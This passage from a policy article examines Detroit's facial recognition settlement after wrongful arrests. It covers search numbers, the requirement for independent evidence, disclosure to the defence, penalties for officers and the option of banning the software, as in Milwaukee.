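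The requirement for independent evidence is probably the most important change, because warnings and sign-offs have not been enough to prevent wrongful arrests. Detroit's 2019 policy called a match only a lead and required an analyst and a supervisor to verify it. The department told Michigan Public that its policy after Williams's arrest included three independent sign-offs. Yet police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023 after a false match and a line-up. In most of the known wrongful arrests, police had been warned that the match was only a lead, according to the ACLU of Maryland.

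### Did the Detroit settlement work?

Detroit police ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of the nine produced a lead, whereas 60% of the 115 requests in 2020 produced a possible match. With so few searches, police have far fewer chances to arrest a look-alike, and the extra checks take little staff time.

The department credits its stricter rules for the decline, but the settlement was not the only cause. In August 2023, after Woodruff sued, the police chief announced that detectives could no longer use face recognition images in line-ups and that two captains would review warrants (Insurance Journal, 2023). Those changes may explain part of the drop.

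There is much less evidence on accuracy. The department says it has no figures on how often searches have led to an arrest or conviction. It has finished the audit of past cases required by the settlement, but could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) for the first days of January lists no searches that broke the rules. A search can follow every rule and still return the wrong person, so the report would be more useful if it also counted false matches.

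Nobody has shown whether the police now solve fewer violent crimes. To find out, researchers could compare similar cases before and after the rules changed, including those where detectives had a usable image but could not run a search.

### Help for the accused

Even good review will miss some mistakes, so the accused needs a way to find them. Paying for more defence lawyers would help but is expensive. A cheaper first step would be to send an investigator to check the alibi of anyone jailed after a face match, which could have freed Jalil Richardson within days.

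Prompt review matters because people may plead guilty before it happens. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told Fortune (2024) that people charged after a match and a line-up often face significant pressure to plead guilty, especially if they have a criminal record.

The defence also has to know about the search. The Detroit settlement requires the police to give their records to the county prosecutor, who was not a party to it, and the ACLU says only that the information "may" then reach the defence. This is weaker than the requirement Michigan Public reported, that police and prosecutors tell defence lawyers about the search. A law that directly required disclosure, as the *Arteaga* ruling did in New Jersey, would make the defence more likely to receive the information.

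### Penalties for carelessness

Penalties can make people more careful about what they send to overloaded reviewers. US platforms currently risk little by sending reports with half the fields blank. Lawmakers could charge them a fee for leaving out information they already have. That would be safer than punishing every mistaken report, which might discourage companies from reporting real abuse.

Detroit treats any breach of its face recognition rules by a police officer as major misconduct, and the penalty is dismissal. This should discourage shortcuts, but it might also discourage officers from admitting mistakes. Under the *Osorio* ruling, detectives also risk having to defend an uncorroborated arrest in court.

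### Not using the software

An agency that cannot afford proper review can decide not to use the software. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, welcomed the fall in Detroit's searches but told BridgeDetroit that the number should be zero. Michigan's state police argue that a ban would force examiners to compare images by hand, making investigations slower and more expensive. The state police also run searches for other forces, so a ban in one city would not protect its residents from a false match made elsewhere.

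*Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) reports that Milwaukee's police have stopped using face recognition, but cases that involved it are still in the courts. Some defence lawyers there are asking how accurate the matches were and whether anyone disclosed them. A city that bans the software would also need to audit its old cases, as Detroit did, to find people police arrested without independent evidence.
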